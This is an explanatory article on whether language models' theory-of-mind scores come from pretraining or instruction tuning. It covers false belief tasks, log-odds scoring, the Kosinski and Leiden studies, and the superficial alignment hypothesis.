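# Do language models' theory-of-mind scores come from pretraining or from instruction tuning?

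## What theory-of-mind tests ask and how language models are trained

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s in children, adults and apes, often with stories or staged scenes in which one character knows less than the audience. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text, now answer many of the same questions, and researchers disagree about where the answers come from. A model goes through several phases of training before the public uses it. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. The later phases, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and holds a dialogue.

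In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote short stories in which someone moves an object. They had versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 complete a sentence about where the main character thinks the object is or goes to get it. The largest base model, davinci, which had only been pretrained, named the right place for 60.4% of the stories. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, did so for 73.4%. Guessing at random between the two places would score 50%. The instruction training may have taught the model something about minds, or it may have made knowledge from pretraining easier to use. It is also possible that both versions were mostly responding to the wording of a familiar kind of story.

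### The false belief task

The stories follow a pattern that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in the early 1980s. In one, Sean puts his book in a box and leaves the room. While he is out, Anna moves the book to a basket. When Sean comes back and wants to read, he will look in the box because he has no way of knowing that the book was moved. A subject who answers "the basket" has reported where the book is instead of where Sean believes it is.

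In a false belief task, a character misses a change, and the subject must say what that character believes or will do. In Wimmer and Perner's version, a boy called Maxi goes out to play and his mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) recount in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* that no child of three or four correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, while 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did.

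A correct answer to Sean's story is weak evidence of theory of mind by itself, because a model that always names the place where the character first put the object will pass every false belief story of this form without tracking anyone's beliefs. The task therefore needs a control, the true belief condition, in which Sean watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen. The right answer is then the basket, so this model fails. A model that always names the object's current location passes every true belief story but fails every false belief one. To do well on both, a subject has to change its answer according to what Sean saw, which is why Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a fair test of theory of mind must count both conditions.

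Sean leaves the room in both versions, but Anna moves the book before he goes in one and after he goes in the other. A model therefore cannot tell them apart by his departure alone. Some of the wording still differs, since one version has "watches" and the other has "while he is away".

### The 192-passage test

Much of the evidence on pretraining and post-training comes from one set of stories, the one that Trott and colleagues wrote for GPT-3. It has 12 scenarios, each in 16 versions, which makes 192 passages. The 16 versions come from crossing four choices with two options each:

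- The belief state: the main character sees the move (true belief) or misses it (false belief).
- The cue in the final sentence: an explicit cue names the belief ("Sean thinks the book is in the..."), and an implicit cue names only an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the...").
- The place that the passage mentions first: the object's starting place or its end place.
- The place that the passage mentions last: again the start or the end.

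The last two choices are there because a language model may favour a word that came up recently or one that came up first. In the full text of Sean's story, he picks up a sweater from the basket just after putting the book in the box. The sweater plays no part in the plot, but it lets the basket appear early in the passage and helps to give each place exactly two mentions. Across the whole set, a model that always named the most recently mentioned place would be right for 96 of the 192 passages, no better than chance, and so would a model that always named the first. The choice of cue matters more than the test's designers had reason to expect, because the verb "think" by itself shifts the answers of models and people.

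The human baseline is about 83%, though it depends a good deal on which responses are excluded. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each read one passage and filled in one word. The researchers excluded 513 people who wrongly answered at least one of two questions about where the object was at the start and at the end, and 30 more for other reasons. The remaining 613 were right 82.7% of the time. Accuracy was 55.8% with everyone included, and 73.1%, slightly below the model's score, with only the answers that named neither place removed. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which looks more like inattention than trouble with beliefs, so 82.7% is probably the better estimate for people who have read the story. It is still a rough benchmark, and a model could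 score higher.

The scenarios were new when the researchers gave them to GPT-3, so the model could not have memorised them, but later models might have. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the published training data of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models and found no copy of the test. They ran the test on 17 models, and Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran it on 41 in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*.

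### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token which in fact came next gets more. The quantity that training drives down is

Loss = −Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it),

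where the sum runs over every position in the text. If a novel contains the words "she looked for her keys in the drawer", the update makes "drawer" a little more probable after "in the" in that context. Nobody marks the sentence as evidence of what the character believes. For OLMo 2, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, report that this phase took 90 to 95% of the computation that went into the base models. Its data mix held about 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95% of them from the web.

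Many developers now add a phase called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. The model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller and more specialised mixture of text, often with extra code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. Walsh and colleagues drew their mid-training text from a pool that included 17 billion tokens of instruction data from the FLAN collection. For the next generation of models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) included both instructions and "thinking traces", which are long written-out examples of reasoning. Their stated purpose was to lay the groundwork for post-training.

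The developers of both families release their base models after mid-training. This complicates the comparison because the base models have already been trained on many instructions with suitable answers, although they have not had a training phase devoted to behaving as an assistant.

That begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developers collect instructions, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to reproduce the answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) puts it flatly: SFT is "no different from pre-training", since in both the model learns to predict the next token. The loss has the same form as before,

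Loss = −Σ log P(answer | instruction),

with the small difference that it counts only the tokens of the answer. An SFT example might contain the question "Where will Sean look for his book?" and the answer "In the box, because he did not see Anna move it." The model would learn that answer just as it learned the line about the keys. The change lies in the data.

Preference training also changes the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns from their choices to give any answer a score, called the reward. The language model then writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the compared pairs, without the second model, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Reinforcement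 Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that instruction tuning moves a model token by token toward a specific text, while RLHF uses comparisons between better and worse whole responses.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the recipe that OLMo 2's developers followed for post-training, ends with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or an instruction with precise requirements. The usual name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward now comes from the check and not from a model of human taste, but the mathematical aim is the same as in RLHF. In the notation of *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), training maximises

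E[R(x)], with x drawn from the model's own output,

that is, the average reward R over the answers that the model itself produces. The expression contains no human text for the model to match. Any wording will do if it earns the reward. Reasoning-tuned models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, usually get much of their training this way; Olmo 3 Think, for instance, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

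Asking whether the scores come from prediction or tuning therefore mixes two differences, one in the data and one in the objective. A tuned model may beat its base version because it was trained on better examples, still using only next-token prediction. The GPT-3 result may be an example. According to *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 without RLHF, by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had marked 7 out of 7. Trott and colleagues had deliberately excluded RLHF models because feedback arguably adds a training signal beyond the statistics of language. If OpenAI changed nothing else between davinci and text-davinci-002, which outsiders cannot check, then the thirteen-point gain came without any change to the next-token loss. Human preferences still influenced the training,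 because the raters' marks determined which model outputs went into the data.

Models released as "instruct" versions have not all had the same kinds of training. Among the models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, the instruct version of K2-V2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, had only SFT. The Llama 3 versions had SFT and DPO, and the OLMo versions had SFT, DPO and RLVR. A difference in scores between the base and instruct versions of K2-V2 must therefore come from SFT, which uses new data but the same loss as pretraining. In OLMo, the difference could come from any of the three phases, but the developers saved a copy of the model after each one, so researchers can look for the phase in which a score changes.

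### Scoring a model with and without a written answer

Researchers score models on these stories in two ways. In log-odds scoring the model writes nothing. The researcher feeds in the passage up to the gap, "Sean thinks the book is in the", and reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the two places as the next word. The score is

log-odds = log P(start place) − log P(end place).

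In Sean's story, the start is the box and the end is the basket. A positive score means the model gives the box a higher probability than the basket, which is correct in the false belief condition, while a negative score means the basket has the higher probability, which is correct in the true belief condition. The table shows example calculations using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

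| Condition | P(box) | P(basket) | Log-odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 0.30 | 0.10 | +1.10 | correct |
| True belief, no change | 0.30 | 0.10 | +1.10 | wrong |
| True belief, small change | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.29 | wrong |
| True belief, large change | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 | correct |

A model whose results are the first and second rows has ignored what Sean saw, and gets one of the two stories right. A model whose results are the first and third rows also gets one right, but its probabilities shifted in the correct direction when Sean watched the move. Because the two models have the same accuracy, Trott and colleagues also test for sensitivity in both of their studies, meaning whether the log-odds are reliably lower in the true belief condition than in the false belief condition, with the cue and the order of mention held constant. A model can be sensitive to belief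 and still have mediocre accuracy if something else in the passage makes it strongly favor one place.

Log-odds scoring ignores the 60% of the probability in the first row that goes to other words, such as "kitchen". When a word spans several tokens, Trott and colleagues add up the log probabilities of its tokens. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also correct for the chance that the word continues, since some of the probability that a model gives to "basket" may belong to "basketball".

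The other method is to let the model write its answer and then mark it. The choice made almost no difference for text-davinci-002, which Trott and colleagues scored at 74.5% with log-odds and 73.4% when they took its single most probable next word. But one word is a very short answer. When there is room for a longer one, a tuned model will reply to the question, while a base model continues the text in whatever way seems likely and may never answer, so the prompt's format alone can change the base model's score. Most direct comparisons of base and tuned models use log-odds scoring because it compares the two on equal terms.

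Testing models with unfinished sentences is biased against tuned models, because post-training accustoms them to questions in a chat format with special markers for each speaker's turn. In a 2026 study, Trott and colleagues gave 21 tuned models the same stories a second time, using the chat format and adding a direct question ("Where does David think the wine is?") before the sentence to complete. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. The disadvantage seems real but small. It could be larger for reasoning-tuned models, because scoring the first word of the answer gives them no chance to reason.

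### Other social tests, and the choice of models

The false belief task covers a small part of how people reason about each other. Second-order belief tests cover beliefs about other people's beliefs. In an item from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is...". The Strange Stories test whether a reader can explain why a character said something that was not literally true, such as a joke or a white lie. Faux pas tests involve judging whether somebody in a story has said something awkward or hurtful without realising it. SocialIQa has multiple-choice questions about why people act as they do in everyday situations and how others will feel about it. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) lists faux pas items, SocialIQa and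 recursive mindreading among its tests for both the base and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

In people, scores on different theory-of-mind tests often correlate poorly with each other, as Trott and colleagues point out, so the tests should not be treated as interchangeable. A phase of training could well raise a model's score on one test without changing its scores on the others.

Comparing base and tuned models requires access to both, and the leading laboratories seldom release the base version. For a time, OpenAI sold access to a base model, *davinci-002*, which it described as "not trained with instruction following" and which had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set the model's shutdown for 28 September 2026. Some developers publish the parameters of their tuned models but not those of the base versions. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen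 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size, has no released base model.

Research on the question has therefore moved to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and to families that come in both base and instruct versions. The 2026 study tested 41 models from five families. Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 have both versions, while Pythia has only base versions. Trott and colleagues also advise against closed models because outsiders can hardly tell whether the test was in the training data, most providers do not disclose a model's size or how they tuned it, and a provider can withdraw a model at any time, as OpenAI did with text-davinci-002. However, open-weight models with a published base version tend to be smaller and weaker than the best closed ones. The largest in the main sample had 32 billion parameters, with a few of about 70 billion in a supplementary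 test, and the researchers acknowledge that state-of-the-art closed models would plausibly do better on the same stories.

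## The view that predicting text is enough

Some researchers hold that pretraining alone enables a model to answer false-belief questions. Much text is about people, and what happens in it depends on what the writer and the characters believe. A model that predicts such text well would need some internal record of those beliefs, even if nobody trained it to be an assistant.

Andreas (2022) stated this argument early and carefully in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Andreas claims that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of the people in the text. Andreas also claims that these representations affect what the model predicts, much as a person's beliefs affect what that person says. The paper does not claim that the models are like people in any general way.

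### From predicting words to tracking beliefs

The argument starts from a simple picture of how text comes about. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I on the basis of them, and produces an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p(agent), then I ~ p(intention | B, D), then U ~ p(utterance | I).

The training data contain only utterances, but one writer's beliefs usually shape a whole document, so its early sentences help predict its later ones. Andreas's example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that...". Hardly anyone believes this, but predicting the next words well depends on what else such a writer would believe.

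Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten propositions from a single author, with no label for the author's type.

A short calculation shows why it pays to work out who is writing. Suppose that the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. A predictor that ignores authorship gives a probability of 1/2 that the next proposition will come from set A. If the first four all came from A, the author cannot be B-type, and an O-type author would have produced that run only one time in 16. The odds are therefore 16 to 1 in favour of an A-type author, and

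P(next from A) = 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2 ≈ 0.97.

When the next proposition does come from A, the loss on that choice is −log 0.97 = 0.03 instead of −log 0.5 = 0.69.

Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. This accuracy is about the highest possible if each proposition is one token, because an O-type author will sometimes pick five propositions in a row from the same set. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for A-type articles, the network wrote A-type text 89% of the time.

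Andreas describes a similar result for real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. The activation of one unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Nobody had tuned either network to follow instructions, so next-token training can evidently produce a usable representation of a writer's state. However, liking or disliking a product is a much simpler state than holding a mistaken belief about where something is.

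In a false belief story, the author knows that the book is in the basket but Sean does not, so the word that follows "Sean goes to get the book from the" depends on Sean's information rather than the author's. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, its loss on that word falls by 0.59. On this view, training with enough data and parameters should find whatever internal computation makes that reduction possible.

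This last step is the weakest. Tracking beliefs improves a model's predictions only at words that depend on a character's mistaken belief and can't be predicted from anything simpler. If one word in every 100,000 were like this (an invented figure), the average loss would fall by only 0.000006 per token. A crude rule such as "people look for things where they left them" would achieve much of that reduction. The usual reply is that larger models trained on more text run out of easy improvements and then make the rarer ones. The timing, at least, fits this reply. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) found that false belief scores rise above chance only in larger models and relatively late in pretraining, though post-training then raises them further.

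Andreas's examples of models handling different people's beliefs do not separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning. In one, Pat watches a demonstration in which a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. The model writes that Pat predicts they will fall at the same rate when the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, but that Pat expects the ball to land first when the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration. According to a footnote, the model is text-davinci-002, a tuned model.

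### Kosinski's forty tasks

The best-known evidence for this view comes from a February 2023 paper. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that text-davinci-003 solved about 92% of a set of new false belief tasks, comparable with nine-year-old children. Kosinski proposed that the ability had emerged as a by-product of the models' improving command of language. However, the stories had no true belief controls, and critics soon showed that small changes to them could make the model fail.

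Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, then revised the stories and added controls, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2024. It has 40 tasks. Half of them are transfer stories like Sean's. The other half are unexpected contents stories, in which, for example, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". Each task has four versions:

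- In the false belief version, Sam reads the label and does not look inside.
- In the first control, Sam opens the bag and looks before reading the label.
- In another, the label is correct.
- In the last, a cousin phones to tell Sam what is really in the bag, and Sam believes it.

The transfer stories have matching controls, in which the character watches the move, hears about it afterwards, or comes back to find the object still in its original place. Kosinski then made a reversed copy of every version by swapping the two key words, which gives eight scenarios per task. Each scenario had one prompt about the facts and another about the character's belief. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly.

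The controls lowered text-davinci-003's score from 90% on the original stories to 60% on the revised ones, and to 20% once the true-belief versions also counted. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, a score Kosinski compares with that of six-year-olds. This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not simply assume the character was always wrong.

A model must answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve a task, so the scores exaggerate the differences between models. If errors were independent, a model that answered 90% of the prompts correctly would solve 19% of the tasks, and one that answered 98% correctly would solve 72%. A jump from 20% to 75% could therefore reflect a gain of about eight percentage points in accuracy on individual prompts, rather than the sudden appearance of a new ability. The scoring is also stricter than in most studies of children, so the comparison with six-year-olds probably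 underestimates GPT-4.

### Base and tuned models in Kosinski's series

Kosinski attributes the rise to training on language full of mental states and of characters with false beliefs. Judging that inference requires knowing which of the 11 models had only been pretrained, but the names and dates in the study make this hard to tell. The study dates davinci-001 to May 2020, when OpenAI introduced the original GPT-3, but the preprint gives the full name as text-davinci-001. According to *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, that was an instruction-tuned model. OpenAI's index of its models listed the same supervised method for text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, and had no entry for text-ada-001. The study's entry for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, is ambiguous because a supplementary chart calls it BLOOMZ, the name of an instruction-tuned version.

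| Model | Parameters | Base or tuned | Original stories, no controls | Revised stories with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117 million | base | almost none | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | base | almost none | 0% |
| ada-001 | 350 million | probably tuned | almost none | 0% |
| babbage-001 | 1.3 billion | tuned (SFT) | almost none | 0% |
| curie-001 | 6.7 billion | tuned (SFT) | almost none | 0% |
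| BLOOM or BLOOMZ | 176 billion | unclear | about 30% | 0% |
| davinci-001 | about 175 billion | tuned (SFT) | about 30% | 0% |
| davinci-002 | about 175 billion | tuned (SFT) | 70% | 5% |
| davinci-003 | about 175 billion | tuned (RLHF) | about 92% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | about 175 billion | tuned for dialogue | not reported | 20% |
| GPT-4 | unknown | tuned (RLHF) | 95% | 75% |

Only GPT-1 and GPT-2 XL are certain to be base models, and the larger of the two has less than a hundredth of davinci's parameters. Every model that solved at least one of the revised tasks was tuned. The series cannot show that pretraining is enough because it includes no large model known to be a base model.

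Size or better pretraining must matter too, because babbage-001 and curie-001 had instruction tuning and solved none of the tasks. *Making sense of transformer success* describes theory of mind as increasing with scale, with none in models below 100 billion parameters and progressively more in larger ones. But the three davinci models scored 0%, 5% and 20% despite having about the same estimated size. Between the first and the second, OpenAI moved from GPT-3 to what it called GPT-3.5, so the pretraining may have changed along with the tuning. Between the second and the third, the known change is the switch from supervised fine-tuning to RLHF, so this step looks most like an effect of post-training.

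OpenAI compared GPT-4 with its base version, but on school and professional exams rather than social reasoning. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average on multiple-choice questions of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. Some individual scores changed much more. The score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. The nearly unchanged average is encouraging for the pretraining view and makes it plausible that GPT-4's base version would have done well on Kosinski's tasks, though Kosinski tested only the tuned version.

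Kosinski also reports that scores on the two kinds of task correlate at 0.98 across the models, and suggests that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, explains both. But most of the models scored at or near zero and GPT-4 scored far higher than the rest, so almost any general improvement, including better instruction following, would produce a similar correlation. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the journal, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for further tests of alternative explanations such as associative learning, as researchers do with animals.

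### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Anyone who holds that the ability comes from pretraining has to explain why the models that pass tend to be tuned ones. The usual explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, meaning post-training, teaches it which format to use with users. In the case of Sean's story, a base model would already have what it needs to predict that he will go to the box, and tuning would only teach it to give that as an answer.

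Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter base version of Meta's LLaMa on only 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human judges compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4. It also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

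A thousand examples can hardly teach a model most of what it needs to plan trips and give parenting advice, so most of that knowledge must come from pretraining. The experiment is less informative about theory of mind, because the judges rated the overall quality of the answers and nobody gave the model a false belief task. It also shows only that a little tuning has a large effect, not whether more tuning, or a different kind, would add an ability that the base model lacks.

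Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis more precise. They ask how much information one has to add to a model before it does a task well. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when it can use θ.

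The program includes any prompt, training examples or altered parameters, but not the model itself. If C(T, δ) is the length of the shortest program without access to the model, then the difference

C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

is the amount of information that the model contains about the task. On this definition a clever prompt, a small fine-tuning set and a small change to the weights are all short programs, and the hypothesis becomes the claim that pretrained models make short programs sufficient for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers measured the shortest that they could find.

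They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on three open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some tasks, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. The comparison between training stages is more relevant to theory of mind. Pretraining first made strong performance possible, but getting the best performance from a base model could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same level.

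A base model may contain what it needs to pass false belief tasks, in the sense that passing them takes far less additional information with the model than without it, yet still need more than any prompt can supply. That result would be consistent with Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, but it would contradict the stronger claim that a good prompt can replace tuning.

Other recent work also finds that tuning does more than set the format, at least in mathematics and similar reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that a model's formatting stops improving after as few as 100 examples, while its reasoning keeps improving with more. In the paper's own experiments on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a little supervised training on format alone was enough to teach it, and reinforcement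 learning then improved the reasoning.

That improvement still seems to depend on what the model learned in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model from different points in pretraining. Copies that scored higher before reinforcement learning also scored higher afterwards on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Whether reinforcement learning added new abilities or only made existing ones more reliable depended on how the researchers combined the training phases. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the more general criticism that experiments like LIMA show that superficial methods work to some degree but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial.

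It is unclear how far the results from mathematics apply to theory-of-mind tests. A mathematical problem may take many steps, and training can improve each one, whereas the stories about Sean require only a one-word answer. If tuning mainly teaches format on any task, it should do so on these stories, particularly when answers are scored by log-odds.

### The parallel with child development

Developmental psychologists have a related debate about children. On one view, the ability to reason about beliefs rests largely on an innate mechanism. On another, the language exposure hypothesis, children build it partly from the language they hear. Trott and colleagues designed their GPT-3 study to test this hypothesis, and they list several possible sources in speech: verbs such as "know" and "believe", the structure of conversation, and sentences that place one claim inside another, such as "Mary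 thought that Fred went to the movies". That sentence can be true even if Fred stayed at home, so children can use sentences like it to talk about a belief separately from the facts.

Several kinds of study link this language to theory of mind. Kosinski cites work in which children do better on theory-of-mind tests if their families talk more together or if they know more words for mental states. Other studies find that people who had very little exposure to language when young develop theory of mind late. Much of this evidence is correlational, and talkative families may differ in many other ways too. Trott and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that not all of the evidence is causal.

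The parallel makes one step of the prediction argument more plausible: that ordinary language carries usable information about how beliefs work. It cannot show that a language model extracts that information. Children who hear "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies" can also see Mary's face and follow her gaze, and they may have an innate mechanism that the sentence helps to develop. Evidence that language helps children, or even that they need it, therefore doesn't show that language alone would be enough.

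The inference works better in the other direction, because if a model trained only on text passes, text can be enough for that level of performance, whatever children do. Trott and colleagues used GPT-3 in this way and found a partial effect. When they predicted people's answers from the model's log-odds, adding what the character had seen improved the prediction, so people responded to the character's knowledge in a way that the model's probabilities did not capture. The same was true of all 41 models in the later study. Exposure to text therefore seems to account for some but not all human sensitivity to belief, at least in models of that size, even though GPT-3 was trained on more language than a person meets in a lifetime. The GPT-3 result comes from text-davinci-002, so even this estimate of what exposure can do reflects some instruction tuning.

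### What the view predicts

If predicting text is enough, a large base model should pass false belief tasks and their true belief controls when the scoring does not require it to behave like an assistant. What the character saw should shift its log-odds about as much as it shifts the tuned version's. A better prompt, such as one that presents the story as a comprehension exercise or includes a few solved examples, should close most of any remaining gap. Scores should also rise during pretraining and with the size of the base model.

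The thirteen-point gap between davinci and text-davinci-002 is some evidence against the view, since both models had the same task of filling in one missing word. A defender can reply that davinci had the ability and that an unfinished story was a poor way to bring it out. If that is right, there must be some prompt that would raise davinci to the tuned model's level without changing its weights.

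## The view that instruction tuning supplies the ability

The opposing view is that no prompt would raise davinci's score that far, because post-training adds something that pretraining leaves out. Few words in ordinary text depend on what somebody mistakenly believes, but most answers in an assistant's training data depend on what another person wants and already knows. Someone who asks "Do you know how to get wine out of a carpet?" wants instructions, and a human rater would mark down the answer "yes". This training may give a model far more practice at working out what people have in mind than novels and web pages do.

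The strong form of this view implies that base models cannot attribute beliefs at all. The milder form is that they can do so weakly, and that tuning strengthens the ability itself as well as the habit of answering questions.

### Eleven models and two groups of children

Much of the case comes from a study at Leiden University. In the spring of 2023, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, gave 11 language models the same tests as 73 children at two schools in the Netherlands. Four were base models: Falcon-7B, Meta's LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, GPT-3's davinci, and BLOOM. The seven tuned models were the instruct version of Falcon-7B, Google's Flan-T5, PaLM 2 and PaLM 2-chat, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. There were four tests:

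- The first-order Sally-Anne test is a false belief task like the story about Sean, with a ball that Anne moves from Sally's box to her own basket.
- The second-order version is about an ice-cream van that moves from the fountain to the swings. The driver tells both Sally and Anne, but Sally does not know that Anne has heard, so Sally thinks Anne has gone to the fountain.
- The Strange Stories test has seven scenes. In one, a girl who hoped for a rabbit unwraps a pile of books and tells her parents that she is happy with them.
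- The Imposing Memory test has two longer stories, with 12 true-or-false questions about facts and 10 about what the characters think, up to five levels deep. A third-level statement is that Helen thought Sam did not believe she knew where the shop was.

The 37 children aged seven and eight took the first three tests, and the 36 aged nine and ten took the last. On the Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories, children earned one point for a correct answer and up to two more for explaining the answer when asked "Why?". Two expert raters agreed on the explanation scores. The researchers converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 1.

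The original Sally-Anne tests and Strange Stories are probably in the models' training data. The researchers therefore used three versions of each: the original, one with different names and objects, and a new story that kept only the underlying idea, such as irony or second-order false belief. The Imposing Memory stories needed no variants because nobody had published them.

No base model reached the children's overall mean, but several of the larger tuned models did, and GPT-4 scored well above all the others. The pattern is less consistent on the individual tests.

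| Test | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, first-order | LLaMA, davinci and BLOOM above the children | GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM 2 and PaLM 2-chat above the children |
| Sally-Anne, second-order | LLaMA, davinci and BLOOM at or below the children | only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo above the children |
| Strange Stories | below the children on most items; all but Falcon-7B above them on the hardest | several large models level with or above the children throughout |
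| Imposing Memory | all below the children | almost all below the children; GPT-4 above |

Changing the wording of the Strange Stories made almost no difference to the larger tuned models' scores, so their skill with jokes and white lies seems to carry over to new situations. Performance on second-order belief held up less well, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo both scored well below the children when the story was completely new.

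### Tuning as a kind of upbringing

Van Duijn and colleagues accept that models learn most of their capacities in pretraining, and they describe base models as essentially complete. On their account, instruction tuning teaches a model to apply what it knows, and may also give it an "enhanced capacity for coordinating with an interaction partner's perspective".

This idea comes from a comparison with human development. According to Paul Grice, Michael Tomasello and others, human communication is fundamentally cooperative because it works only if each person is willing to consider what the other knows and means. Children who make that effort make themselves understood and win approval, while those who don't may be left out. Post-training similarly rewards answers that suit the user's purpose and penalises those that don't. If years of such rewards help children to take another person's perspective,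 post-training might do the same for a model, which would raise its theory-of-mind scores.

This explanation of why tuning might help is reasonable, but it depends on a transfer that the study did not test. Low marks for unhelpful answers train a model to track what its user wants, but Sean is a character in a story and never talks to the model. A person could be attentive in conversation and still lose track of who knows what in a complicated plot.

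The idea of reward also fits some of the tuned models better than others. Falcon-7B-Instruct and Flan-T5 were fine-tuned on example answers, without rewards for good ones. Both did relatively poorly on the Sally-Anne tests, as the hypothesis predicts, but they were also by far the smallest of the seven models, so the study cannot separate the effect of reward from that of size. In 2026, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, members of the same group, returned to the hypothesis with 17 open models and described the answer as "nuanced".

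### Weaknesses of the comparison

Most of the 11 models have no base or tuned counterpart in the study. It includes no tuned version of BLOOM or LLaMA, and no base version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM 2 or Flan-T5. GPT-4 is larger than all four base models, so its lead could come from its size or better pretraining. Davinci and text-davinci-003 are about the same size but may differ in pretraining as well as tuning.

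Falcon-7B and its instruct version are the clearest comparison because they are the only pair that isolates tuning. Hugging Face's *falcon 7b instruct* page lists 250 million tokens of fine-tuning data, about two thirds of them chat, against 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. The tuned version failed every second-order question. On the new second-order story, models generally fell below the children's level, but the base version was the exception. These results may partly reflect luck, since there were so few second-order questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 may have had little ability for tuning to strengthen. Still, the comparison gives the view no support on second-order belief.

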